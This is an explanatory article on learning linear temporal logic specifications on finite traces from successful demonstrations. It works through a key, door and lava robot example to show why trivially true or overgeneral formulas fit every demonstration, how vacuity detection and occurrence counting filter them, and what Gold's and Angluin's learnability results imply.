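# The subset principle and trivially true formulas in learning temporal specifications from demonstrations

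## What does it mean for a temporal formula to fit a demonstration?

Learning a temporal specification from demonstrations means recovering the rules of a task from recordings of people who carried it out successfully. A computer program, called the learner, takes the recordings and returns a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about order and time, such as "fetch the key before opening the door". Such formulas are hard to write by hand, and people often get them wrong. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, report that the shortage of usable specifications is a major bottleneck in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems safe.

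Successful demonstrations alone are not enough to identify the right formula, because very permissive formulas fit them equally well. The subset principle, which comes from research on how children learn language, is to choose the most specific hypothesis that fits. Both "fits" and "most specific" can be defined exactly with a little logic.

### What a learned formula is for

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, name three uses for a learned formula. A synthesis algorithm can construct a controller that satisfies it. The formula can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Finally, it can serve as a monitor that checks whether an execution was acceptable. Shah and colleagues tested their monitor on combat flying exercises by comparing its results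 with the judgments of an expert acting as commander.

The reward can simply be 1 for a trace that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other, as in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017). They prefer this to the usual method, which infers a numerical score for each kind of place the agent can be in, and they illustrate why with a grid world where an agent must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. The scores that the usual method inferred from demonstrations led the agent safely round the lava in the original grid. When they removed one recharging tile and kept the scores, the best-scoring path went through the lava, whereas the specification "never touch lava" does not depend on the layout.

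Planning raises the same concern, because a robot often has to work somewhere other than where people demonstrated the task. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, and avoid coral. The method learns the task from demonstrations as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. The method then computes a strategy for reaching the goal while the fish move. Automata are closely related to temporal formulas and somewhat more expressive. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses a reward machine, an automaton that also emits a reward at each step.

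### Traces and the four operators

A proposition is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is at the door". A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each listing the propositions that are true at that step. A demonstration is a trace of someone carrying out the task successfully.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a specification language for concurrent programs, and its standard reading is over infinite traces, which suits programs that are meant to run for ever. Demonstrations end. The variant for finite traces is LTLf, and later work on learning mostly follows the definitions in De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Formulas combine propositions by means of "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators. Each formula is true or false at each step of a trace:

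- X φ (next): there is a next step, and φ holds at it.
- F φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ (always): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now up to that one, not counting that one.

Only the temporal operators X and U are basic. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first step.

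Two details are easy to get wrong. First, φ U ψ requires ψ to happen, so a trace in which φ holds throughout and ψ never comes violates it. Second, X φ is false at the last step of a trace whatever φ is, because there is no next step. At that step, "not next d" is therefore true and "next not d" is false. More surprisingly, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, G F d requires d to recur forever over infinite traces but requires only that d hold at the last step of a finite trace.

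### A key, a door and some lava

In this example, a robot's sensor shows one of four symbols at each step: e for an empty cell, k for the key, d for the door and l for lava. Every run lasts four steps, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible traces. Each symbol acts as a proposition, and exactly one holds at each step. (If any combination could hold, a step could take 16 forms and there would be 65,536 traces.) Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) also define LTLf with one symbol per step in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. They note that this loses nothing, since a whole set of propositions can count as one symbol.

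The robot should reach the door, never touch lava, and fetch the key before the door. As a formula:

F d ∧ G ¬l ∧ (¬d U k)

The until clause requires the robot to reach the key at some step without having been at the door at any earlier step. The task needs a temporal language because of this clause. Whether standing at the door counts as success depends on where the robot has been, and a score attached only to the door cell can't capture that. Shah and colleagues use formulas of much the same shape: a conjunction of things that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and orderings between subtasks. They write the orderings with the same "not this until that" pattern. One of their test tasks was setting a dinner table.

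Someone demonstrates the task three times and produces the traces "e k e d", "k e d e" and "e k d e". The table works through "e k e d", with one row for each part of the formula.

| Part of the formula | Step 1: e | Step 2: k | Step 3: e | Step 4: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | no | no | no | yes |
| F d | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬l | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G ¬l | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬d | yes | yes | yes | no |
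| k | no | yes | no | no |
| ¬d U k | yes | yes | no | no |
| whole formula | yes | yes | no | no |

The temporal rows are easiest to fill in from right to left. F d holds at a step if d holds there or F d holds at the next step. G ¬l holds at a step if ¬l holds there and, unless the trace ends there, G ¬l holds at the next step. ¬d U k holds at a step if k holds there, or if ¬d holds there and ¬d U k holds at the next step. At step 4, the last step, the robot is not at the key, so ¬d U k is false, and it is also false at step 3. It is true at step 2 because the robot is at the key. It is true at step 1 because the robot is not at the door and ¬d U k holds at step 2.

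The whole formula is false at steps 3 and 4 because the key occurs at step 2 and these operators don't depend on earlier steps. But only the first column determines whether a demonstration satisfies the formula. That column contains "yes", so "e k e d" satisfies it. The same procedure gives "yes" for the other two demonstrations.

Three other traces each violate exactly one of the three clauses. The trace "k e e e" never reaches the door, "k l d e" touches lava on the way, and "e d k e" reaches the door before the key.

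### The language of a formula

The language of a formula is the set of all traces that satisfy it. For the key-and-door task, we can count these traces by the step at which the door first appears. It cannot be step 1, since the key has to come earlier. If it is step 2, step 1 must be k and each of the last two steps can be e, k or d, which gives 9 traces. If it is step 3, the first two steps are each e or k, with at least one k (3 ways), and the last step is anything but lava (3 ways), which gives another 9. If it is step 4, the first three steps are each e or k, with at least one k, which gives 7. So the language contains 25 of the 256 possible traces, including the three demonstrations.

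A formula is consistent with a set of demonstrations when every demonstration satisfies it, or equivalently, when its language contains them all. Fit in this sense has no degrees, so a formula whose language contains the three demonstrations and little else fits exactly as well as one whose language contains them and nearly every other trace.

The subset principle compares formulas by their languages. One formula implies another when every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines implication directly as inclusion of one language in the other. If the second language also has at least one trace that the first lacks, the first formula is more specific and the second is more general. The task formula implies G ¬l, whose language has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 traces. G ¬l does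 not imply the task formula, because "e e e e" avoids lava but does not complete the task, so the task formula is more specific. Many pairs of formulas have no such order. For example, neither G ¬l nor F d is more specific than the other, because "e e e e" satisfies only G ¬l and "l e e d" satisfies only F d.

Inclusion also depends on which traces count as possible. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) admits every finite trace with at least one step, and Roy and Huang also admit the empty trace unless an environment restricts the choice. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fix the length in advance, as the key-and-door task does. With the length fixed at four, X X X true ("there is a fourth step") holds for every trace, but it would exclude shorter traces if they were possible.

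Checking one trace against one formula is quick, as the table suggests, but comparing two formulas is generally much harder. According to De Giacomo and Vardi, deciding whether one LTLf formula implies another is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. A learner can compare formulas by listing every trace when there are only 256, but not when traces can have any length.

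### The size of a formula

The size of a formula is its number of distinct subformulas, so a part that occurs twice counts once. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) uses this convention. Roy and colleagues give the example (a U X b) ∨ X b, which has size five: a, b, X b, a U X b and the whole formula. The task formula has size ten: the symbols d, l and k, the negations ¬d and ¬l, the clauses F d, G ¬l and ¬d U k, the conjunction of the first two clauses, and the whole formula.

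Other authors count differently, so sizes from different papers are not always comparable. Roy and Huang count the nodes of the formula's syntax tree, counting repeated parts each time and a negated proposition as one node, which gives the task formula a size of nine. Either measure depends on how a formula is written, so F F d and F d differ in size even though they mean the same thing and therefore have the same language.

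### Why the examples are usually successes

A positive example is a trace that satisfies the intended task, and a negative example is a trace labelled as violating it. Neider and Gavran's learner takes a set of each and looks for the smallest formula that every positive example satisfies and every negative example violates. Most research uses both kinds of example. Of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of methods for learning LTL, only two work from positive examples alone, and one of these is by Roy and colleagues. The learner in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) also uses only positive examples, and makes up for the missing negatives by assuming that the demonstrator is keeping some cost low.

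People asked to demonstrate a task show it done properly, so demonstrations usually contain no negative examples, such as a robot walking into lava. Roy and colleagues mention that collecting negative examples for medical devices or self-driving cars could injure patients or pedestrians. They also note that an observer who can only watch a finished system, with no access to its workings, can record what it does but not what it must not do.

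A knowledgeable person can help avoid this problem by rejecting traces without anyone having to enact them. Roy and Huang's learner generates traces for a teacher to label. In their example of a robot that must deliver each object before picking up the next, the learner needed 20 labelled traces to find the intended formula, or 16 when the teacher also gave a hint in ordinary language. The teacher was simulated and always gave the right answer. Real labels contain mistakes, so *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) looks for a small formula that misclassifies less than a chosen fraction of the traces.

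In the key-and-door task, the learner cannot query a teacher, and the labels are reliable. It has three traces, "e k e d", "k e d e" and "e k d e", all labeled correct. It has never received "e d k e" or "k l d e" labeled wrong, so its data give no reason to reject a formula for admitting them. Even the formula "true", which every trace satisfies, fits the data.

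## Why do "true" and weak eventualities fit every successful demonstration?

Let A be the formula for the intended task, and let B be any formula more general than A. Every demonstration satisfies A because the demonstrator carried out the task successfully. Every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B, so every demonstration satisfies B.

A demonstration can rule out a formula only by violating it, and no successful demonstration violates a formula more general than the task. Such a formula therefore fits any number of successful demonstrations, whatever the task.

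Additional demonstrations do correct other mistakes. In the three demonstrations of the key-and-door task, the robot never spends two steps in a row at the key, and a learner might take this for a rule. The successful run "k k d e" would refute that rule, but no successful run would refute "eventually reach the door".

Even if the learner sees all 25 traces that complete the task, they give it no information about the other 231. With the length fixed at four, every set of traces is the language of some formula, because a formula can spell out each trace step by step with X and join the descriptions with ∨. So 2²³¹ languages (about 3 × 10⁶⁹) fit the demonstrations perfectly, one for each way of allowing or forbidding the other 231 traces.

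For this reason, Ehlers, Gavran and Neider (2020) call the problem ill-defined in *Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only*. The possible answers range from "true" to a specification that allows exactly the demonstrations. Negative examples alone would cause the opposite problem, because "false", which no trace satisfies, excludes them all.

Adding a few negative examples to the demonstrations lets the learner reject weaker formulas. The traces "k e e e", "k l d e" and "e d k e" each violate exactly one of the task's three clauses, so labelling one as a failure rules out every combination of clauses that omits the clause it violates. With all three labelled, the only combination left is the full task formula. Without such labels, the learner can favour the task formula over a weaker one only through a built-in preference, and Gold's 1967 theorem limits what any such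 preference can achieve.

### Weak formulas for the key-and-door task

"True" allows all 256 traces. The weak eventuality F d requires only that the robot be at the door at some step, so it allows 175 traces, including "l l l d".

A learner can also weaken a formula by adding an irrelevant alternative. F d ∨ F l means "reach the door or touch lava". It allows 240 traces and excludes only the 16 in which the robot meets only empty cells or the key. Adding an alternative with ∨ never removes a trace from the language, so a consistent formula stays consistent whatever the alternative is.

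Implications can also be weak, though less obviously. G(l → F k) means "whenever the robot touches lava, it reaches the key afterwards". The robot never touches lava in the three demonstrations, so the condition is never met and the formula holds in all of them. It allows 136 traces. G(l → G ¬k), "after touching lava, the robot never reaches the key", also fits the demonstrations, even though the two formulas contradict each other about what should happen after the robot touches lava.

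The demonstrations satisfy all eight combinations of the task formula's three clauses, counting "true" as the combination with no clauses.

| Formula | Traces allowed | Of these, traces that violate the task |
|---|---|---|
| true | 256 | 231 |
| F d | 175 | 150 |
| ¬d U k | 120 | 95 |
| G ¬l | 81 | 56 |
| F d ∧ G ¬l | 65 | 40 |
| F d ∧ (¬d U k) | 55 | 30 |
| G ¬l ∧ (¬d U k) | 40 | 15 |
| F d ∧ G ¬l ∧ (¬d U k) | 25 | 0 |

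The count for F d ∧ (¬d U k), which omits only the ban on lava, goes as follows. Start with ¬d U k and sort its traces by the step at which the key first appears. Every earlier step must be e or l, and every later step can be anything:

- Key first at step 1: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 traces.
- Key first at step 2: 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 traces.
- Key first at step 3: 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 traces.
- Key first at step 4: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 traces.

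That makes 120 traces, but F d excludes those that never reach the door. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 traces without a door, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of those have no key either, which leaves 65 with a key and no door. Subtracting 65 from 120 gives 55. Leaving out the lava clause therefore more than doubles the number of allowed traces, from 25 to 55, and all 30 extra traces touch lava.

### Why the shortest formula is a poor choice

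Preferring short formulas works reasonably well when the learner has both positive and negative examples. Neider and Gavran point out that a formula that merely spells out the differences between the two sets always fits but tells the user very little. Asking for the smallest formula avoids this.

Their learner tries formula sizes in increasing order, starting from 1. For each size, it constructs a problem in propositional logic (logic without temporal operators) that has a solution exactly when some temporal formula of that size fits the examples. A standard solver looks for a solution, and the learner turns the first one found into a formula. The method also runs when there are no negative examples.

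Given only the three demonstrations, the search stops at formulas of size two. A formula of size one is a single proposition, which concerns only the first step, and none fits because the demonstrations start in different places. At size two, nine formulas fit. Five are ¬d, ¬l, F e, F k and F d, of which ¬d and ¬l also concern only the first step. The other four are d → d and its counterparts for e, k and l, which every trace satisfies. Neider and Gavran do not rank formulas of the same smallest size, so the solver may return any of the nine. Even the most specific of them allow 175 traces, and the search never reaches the task formula, which has size ten.

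(Neider and Gavran treat "true" as an abbreviation for p ∨ ¬p, which has size three, but d → d means the same and is smaller. If "true" counts as a symbol in its own right, it has size one and is the only smallest answer.)

Further demonstrations hardly change this result. All 25 successful traces would eliminate only F e, because "k k d d" contains no empty cell. The smallest formula is only as specific as the negative examples require, and the single negative example "k e e e" would eliminate every candidate except F d.

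*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same failure in software. Its example is a program in which two processes take turns using a shared resource. Given one correct trace, Flie, an existing learner, can output a single proposition, which means that the first process is at its first instruction. Every run starts there, so more traces may not change the answer.

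Requiring the learned formula to have the form G φ does not solve the problem either, since a learner could still return "always eventually, the first process is at its first instruction". Zhang and colleagues' tool lets the user add further conditions, such as banning temporal operators inside φ and having the formula mention the two steps that use the resource as often as possible. With these two conditions, the tool finds the rule that the two processes must never use the resource at the same time. But to choose such conditions, the user has to know roughly what kind of rule to look for.

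Automata have the same problem. Roy and colleagues note that an automaton needs only one state to accept every trace. In the type of automaton that Ehlers and colleagues use, the smallest has no states and also accepts every trace. Both groups therefore use size only as an upper limit and look for a specific language within it.

### How model checkers detect vacuous formulas

Engineers who verify hardware met a related problem well before anyone tried to learn formulas from demonstrations. They use a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. It can produce a run that violates the formula if there is one, but most model checkers don't explain why a formula holds, as Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003) observe in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*. The formula "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of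 a system that never sends a request, so an engineer who sees only that the formula holds may not notice that requests are broken.

Such a formula holds vacuously. Beer and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of vacuity. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes Beer and colleagues' experience that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as standard. It adds that there is no equivalent for the hand-written checks people apply to the work of AI agents.

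A part of a formula has no effect if the system would still satisfy the formula whatever replaced that part. Trying every replacement is impossible, but Kupferman and Vardi's method finds such parts by trying only one replacement for each occurrence, the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. This replacement is "false" if the occurrence is under an even number of negations and "true" if it is under an odd number. If the system still satisfies the altered formula, the original holds vacuously.

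Ball and Kupferman apply this test to a finite set of runs, and a set of demonstrations is also a finite set of runs. Replacing k with "false" in G(l → F k) gives G ¬l, because F false can never hold. The three demonstrations also satisfy G ¬l, so the original formula was vacuous. The new formula, G ¬l, is one of the task's real clauses. Replacing l with "false" in F d ∨ F l leaves F d, which removes the irrelevant alternative.

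"True", written as e ∨ ¬e, is slightly harder to detect. Replacing one occurrence of e at a time yields either e or ¬e, and each of these fails at the first step of at least one of the three demonstrations, so the test doesn't flag the formula. Ball and Kupferman also describe a stricter version that replaces every occurrence of a part together, using any pattern of true and false values. This version detects the problem because x ∨ ¬x holds whatever x is.

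| Formula | Traces allowed | Result of the vacuity test on the three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| e ∨ ¬e ("true") | 256 | vacuous: e makes no difference |
| F d ∨ F l | 240 | vacuous: reduces to F d (175 traces) |
| G(l → F k) | 136 | vacuous: reduces to G ¬l (81 traces) |
| F d | 175 | not vacuous |

F d passes the test because replacing d, its only proposition, with "false" gives a formula that no trace satisfies. The seven combinations with at least one clause all pass for similar reasons, so the test gives no reason to prefer the task formula to F d.

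Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. F d fits that description, since the demonstrations also satisfy the stronger formula F d ∧ G ¬l. But the tests strengthen a formula only by replacing its existing parts, and no part of F d concerns lava. Chockler, Gurfinkel and Strichman, in *Beyond vacuity*, combine several strengthened versions of a formula to find the strongest one that still holds, but this method also returns F d when it starts from F d. If the tests allowed every possible strengthening, the only formula to pass would be one that allows the demonstrations and nothing else.

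The test can also reject the right formula when there are too few demonstrations. Suppose the learner has seen only "k e d e". The robot starts at the key, so the demonstration still satisfies the task formula when ¬d U k is replaced with the stronger requirement "be at the key at step 1", and the formula counts as vacuous. Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity, and it may mean only that more demonstrations are needed. Here, the formula passes the test once "e k e d" is added.

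The wording of a formula can also affect whether it is judged vacuous. Maggi, Montali and colleagues (2016), in *Semantical Vacuity Detection in Declarative Process Mining*, give two equivalent formulas for which Kupferman and Vardi's method gives different results on the same traces. They propose a definition for finite traces that depends only on a formula's meaning. It is based on whether the formula is satisfied or violated after each step, and whether later steps could still change that. This definition would not classify F d as vacuous either, because the trace changes F d from violated to permanently satisfied when the robot reaches the door.

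### Filtering by counting occurrences

Specification miners, programs that search recorded runs for rules, often filter out vacuous results by counting. Texada, a miner described in Lemieux and Beschastnikh's *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, takes a template from the user, such as "x is always followed by y". It tries the events in the log as x and y and, by default, reports the rules that hold throughout the log.

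A learner can also count the points at which a rule could have failed, and how many of those points it passed. The second count is the rule's support. In the three demonstrations, "the key is always followed by the door" could have failed three times and never did, so its support is three. A rule whose condition never occurs has no support, and Texada has an option to leave such rules out. The formula "true" also has no support, because it cannot fail. F d ("the door is eventually reached") would have failed in a demonstration that never reached the door, but all three reached it, so the filter keeps F d.

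Counting also fails to filter out some trivial formulas. The robot's sensor shows one symbol at a time, so all 256 traces satisfy G(k → ¬d), which means that the robot is never at the key and the door at once. The key occurs three times in the demonstrations, so this formula still has a support of three. When Lemieux and Beschastnikh ran Texada on a standard exercise about philosophers who share chopsticks, the output included the equally uninformative rule that a philosopher who is eating is not also hungry.

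Texada takes its events from the log, and lava never appears in the demonstrations. Unless the user names lava, Texada will not test any rule about it, including the correct rule G ¬l.

### What an overgeneral formula costs as a reward

When the learned formula supplies the reward, "true" gives every trace a reward of 1. A robot that stands still in an empty cell gets the same reward as one that completes the task, so the reward cannot guide training, though this failure is easy to notice.

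F d is more dangerous because it produces behaviour that looks purposeful. Of the 175 traces that earn the reward, 110 touch lava. Another 40 avoid lava but reach the door before the key, and only 25 complete the task.

These traces get the same reward, so any small extra incentive can determine which one the robot prefers. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 for each step before the robot reaches the door, to encourage quick routes. Suppose also that the shortest way from the key to the door crosses lava. The route "k l d e" then earns 0.8 and the safe detour "k e e d" earns 0.7, so a robot that learns well will take the lava route. If the task formula were the reward, the lava route would earn −0.2 and the robot would take the detour.

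Neither the training scores nor a monitor that uses F d would reveal the mistake, because both would count every run through the lava as a success. Rechecking the demonstrations would not help, because they satisfy F d. Even a trial run might look fine if the shortest route in the test layout happens to pass the key and avoid the lava.

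## What can be learned from positive examples alone?

Gold published his theorem in the 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. He was motivated partly by the question of how children learn to speak, but in his model a language is just a set of strings, so the model applies equally well to sets of traces.

The learner knows a class of candidate languages in advance. A teacher picks one of them, the target, and shows its members one at a time. The teacher can use any order and can repeat examples, but every member of the target has to appear sooner or later. After each example the learner guesses a language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, whatever order the teacher uses, its guesses eventually settle on one correct description and never change again. To identify the class, a single learner has to do this for every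 language in it. (One language alone would be trivial, since the learner could guess it every time.)

This is a generous standard, because the learner can make any finite number of mistakes and need not know when it has stopped making them. There is in general no way to decide whether the learner has reached its final guess, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) explain in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*.

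The class of all finite languages is easy to identify. A learner can always guess exactly the set of examples it has seen, which eventually includes the whole language. With the length fixed at four, this memorising learner would get the key-and-door task right after seeing all 25 successful traces, but by then it would have nothing left to predict. If the robot can take any number of steps, the task formula allows infinitely many traces, so the learner's guess always leaves some out.

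### Gold's theorem

Gold proved that no learner can use positive examples alone to identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The proof is shortest when the infinite language is the set of all traces.

No learner that identifies every finite language from positive examples can also identify the language of all traces, however much computing power it has. With all possible traces numbered w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, a teacher can start by showing w₁ repeatedly. This is a valid way to present the language that contains only w₁, so the learner must eventually guess that language. The teacher then shows w₂ repeatedly until the learner guesses {w₁, w₂}, moves on to w₃, and so on. Every trace eventually appears, so the teacher has presented the language of all traces, but the learner changes its guess infinitely many times and never settles on that language.

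LTLf is a class of this kind. Even when the length of traces is not fixed, a formula can still list any finite set of them, as long as it marks where each trace ends. For "e k e d" alone, the formula is:

e ∧ X(k ∧ X(e ∧ X(d ∧ ¬X true)))

The last part, ¬X true, means there is no further step. The formula "true" defines an infinite language that includes every finite one, so no learner can identify every LTLf formula from successful demonstrations. Roy and colleagues cite Gold's result for both LTLf and finite automata.

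Banning formulas that merely list traces would not help. The formulas "never touch lava", "touch lava at most once", "touch lava at most twice" and so on, together with "true", all have infinite languages and can be expressed in LTLf. For example, ¬F(l ∧ X F l) allows at most one step in lava. The teacher can show lava-free traces until the learner guesses "never", add traces with one lava step until it guesses "at most once", and continue in the same way. If the teacher eventually includes every trace, the target is "true", and again the learner never settles. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves Gold's result in much the same way, with infinite arithmetic progressions in place of finite languages.

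### Angluin's telltales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Her condition concerns what she called a telltale for a language L, which is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L.

Once the teacher has shown every trace in T, the learner can safely guess L. If the guess is wrong, the target is another language that contains T. That language is not a proper subset of L, so it has at least one trace outside L, and the learner can drop L when the teacher shows that trace. Lust (1986), in *Remarks on the Psychological Reality of the Subset Principle*, quotes Angluin's summary that after the telltale has appeared "we need not fear 'overgeneralization' in guessing L".

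Angluin proved that a class is identifiable exactly when every language in it has a telltale and a program can list the telltale's members, given the language's position in a numbered list. The program need not indicate when a telltale is complete. After n examples, the learner runs the program for n steps on each of the first n languages. It then guesses the first language that contains all the examples and whose telltale members listed so far are all among them. A wrong language earlier in the list can delay the learner only temporarily, because either part of its telltale never appears in the examples, or all of it does and some example eventually falls outside the language.

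Telltales are also necessary. *Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of lecture notes by Shafer (2021), proves that if a learner can identify "true", some finite "locking" sequence of traces must make it guess "true" and keep that guess whatever it sees next. Otherwise the teacher could always find further traces that change the guess and mix them in with the rest, so the learner would never settle. But a learner with a locking sequence for "true" fails on every smaller language that contains those traces, because the teacher can start with the same sequence and the learner will then guess "true" forever.

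In LTLf, "true" has no telltale. For any finite set T of traces, some formula allows exactly the traces in T. Its language contains T and is a proper subset of the set of all traces, so T is not a telltale for "true". The same reasoning applies to the key-and-door formula and to every other formula with an infinite language.

A learner that always picks the most specific formula in LTLf is the memorising learner. After the three demonstrations it guesses a formula that allows only those three traces, after a fourth it guesses one that allows only those four, and so on. If the task were "true", meaning that anything the robot does is acceptable, this learner would never arrive at that formula, and it would never arrive at the key-and-door formula either.

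Whether a language has a telltale depends on what else is in the class. Suppose the candidates are only the eight combinations of the task's three clauses. The trace "l e e e" violates all three clauses, so only "true" allows it, and this single trace is a telltale for "true". The full task formula is the most specific of the eight, so any one demonstration is a telltale for it. A most-specific learner would choose the full formula after seeing only "e k e d", but only because someone had already supplied the right clauses.

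A small change to a class of languages can determine whether it is identifiable from positive examples. Lange and colleagues describe Angluin's work on simple patterns in which some parts can repeat. If every repeating part has to occur at least once, a short string can only come from a short pattern, so it belongs to only finitely many languages in the class. Angluin showed that this is enough for identification. If the repeating parts can also be absent, the class is no longer identifiable, except when the alphabet has only one symbol.

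### What a size bound changes

Another way to restrict the class is to limit formulas to a maximum size n, as Roy and colleagues do. With a fixed set of propositions and operators, only finitely many formulas have size n or less, so the class contains only finitely many languages. Gold's proof does not apply to such a class, because the teacher in the proof needs an infinite sequence of larger and larger languages.

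Every language L in a finite class has a telltale. For each language in the class that is a proper subset of L, pick one trace that belongs to L but not to the smaller language. The picked traces form a finite set, and no proper subset of L in the class contains them all. (If L has no proper subsets in the class, any one of its traces will do.)

The telltale ensures that no consistent formula is more specific than the intended one. But the learner may still have a choice, because another consistent formula can be neither more specific nor more general. Suppose the task is F d, "reach the door", and the size bound is two. If "true" counts as an abbreviation, the formulas within this bound have 21 different languages. One is the language of "true", and the other 20 come from five possible requirements on each of the four symbols: that it holds at the first step, does not hold at the first step,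 holds at the second step, holds eventually, or holds always.

The trace "e e e d" is a telltale for F d. The only more specific languages in the class require the door at the first step, at the second step or at every step, and this trace excludes all three. Yet after seeing only this trace, a learner has three most specific formulas to choose from:

- F d ("reach the door")
- e ("start in an empty cell")
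- X e ("be in an empty cell at the second step")

To be sure of choosing F d, the learner needs examples that rule out every language in the class that does not include all of F d's traces. Lange and colleagues call such a set of examples a characteristic set. Here it needs at least four traces, because for each symbol the class contains a formula that forbids the robot to start there, and only a trace that starts there can rule it out. The traces "d d d d", "e k d e", "k e d e" and "l e e d" are enough. The only languages in the class that contain all four are those of F d and "true", and F d is more specific.

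The same reasoning works for any finite class. The teacher eventually shows every successful trace, so the learner can eventually rule out each language that omits one. After finitely many examples, every consistent language contains the whole target, so the target is the only most specific one. From then on, a learner that picks any most specific consistent formula picks a correct one. It might still switch between equivalent formulas such as F d and F F d, but it can avoid this by always taking the first suitable formula in a fixed list.

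A size bound also removes a computational obstacle. Lange and colleagues present a class that a computer can identify only if it sometimes guesses a language that is too general. For each computer program, the class contains one infinite language and, if the program ever halts, some finite subsets of it. To know whether a more specific choice exists, the learner would have to decide whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do in general (the halting problem). Comparing two LTLf formulas can take a very long time, but it always finishes, so a learner with a size bound can in principle find a most specific formula by comparing every pair. Practical algorithms need a faster method.

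### Where the bound comes from

All of this assumes that the bound is large enough to allow the intended formula. On the key-and-door task, for example, a bound of two leaves only formulas that are too weak.

The demonstrations are not a reliable basis for choosing the size bound n either, so someone has to choose it using other knowledge. A rule that chooses n from the demonstrations and returns a most specific formula of size n or less is itself a learner for the whole of LTLf, so by Gold's theorem there is some formula that it cannot identify.

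### How many demonstrations are enough?

Even with a suitable bound, the result gives no number of demonstrations after which the learner is certain to be right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with a class of only two languages, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the target could still be either language.

The same thing happens with "true" and G ¬l. A most-specific learner guesses G ¬l until a demonstration touches lava and then switches to "true", so it ends up right in both cases. But if lava is in fact allowed, the teacher can show a thousand lava-free traces, or a million, before the first one that touches it. (If every trace had four steps, 82 different demonstrations would settle the matter, since only 81 traces avoid lava.)

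People who demonstrate a task may never show everything it allows. For example, someone free to drive the robot through lava may still prefer not to. Gold's model rules this out by requiring every member of the target to appear. Without that requirement, the learner could keep G ¬l forever, and its formula would forbid something harmless.

The model also ignores how often each example occurs. Shafer gives the example of Alice, who eats lunch with Bob every day and notices that he orders pasta or soup but never salad. She reasonably expects that he won't order salad tomorrow. In Gold's model, a million lunches without salad are no more informative than the first pasta and the first soup. Learners that assign probabilities to examples can use this kind of evidence.

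### Producing valid traces without identifying the task

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's teacher, but after each example their learner must produce a string that the teacher has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the target. They call this generation in the limit and prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every list of infinite languages, including lists that no learner can identify. The languages must be infinite so that the learner never runs out of new strings. LTLf formulas with infinite languages form such a list, so the result covers both "true" and the key-and-door task with traces of any length.

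A learner that chooses the first language in the list that fits the examples will get stuck if a language that properly contains the target comes before the target, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead builds a chain of shrinking languages. A language joins the chain if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier language in the list that also fits. Suppose the list begins with these five formulas and the learner has seen the three demonstrations.

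| Position | Formula | In the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | yes |
| 2 | F d | yes |
| 3 | G ¬l | no, because it does not lie inside F d |
| 4 | F d ∧ G ¬l ∧ (¬d U k) | yes |
| 5 | formula 4 ∧ G ¬(k ∧ X k) | yes |

Formula 5 adds the mistaken rule that the robot never spends two steps in a row at the key. The learner takes a new trace from the last language in the chain, for example "e e k d". This trace is still valid, because every trace that satisfies formula 5 also completes the task. If the teacher later shows "k k d e", that rules out formula 5, and formula 4 becomes the end of the chain.

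The algorithm considers more of the list as examples accumulate. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) shows, as the main step of the proof, that the target eventually enters the chain and stays there. Every later language in the chain is a subset of the target, so from then on every new string the algorithm generates is valid, without the learner needing to know which language in the chain is the target.

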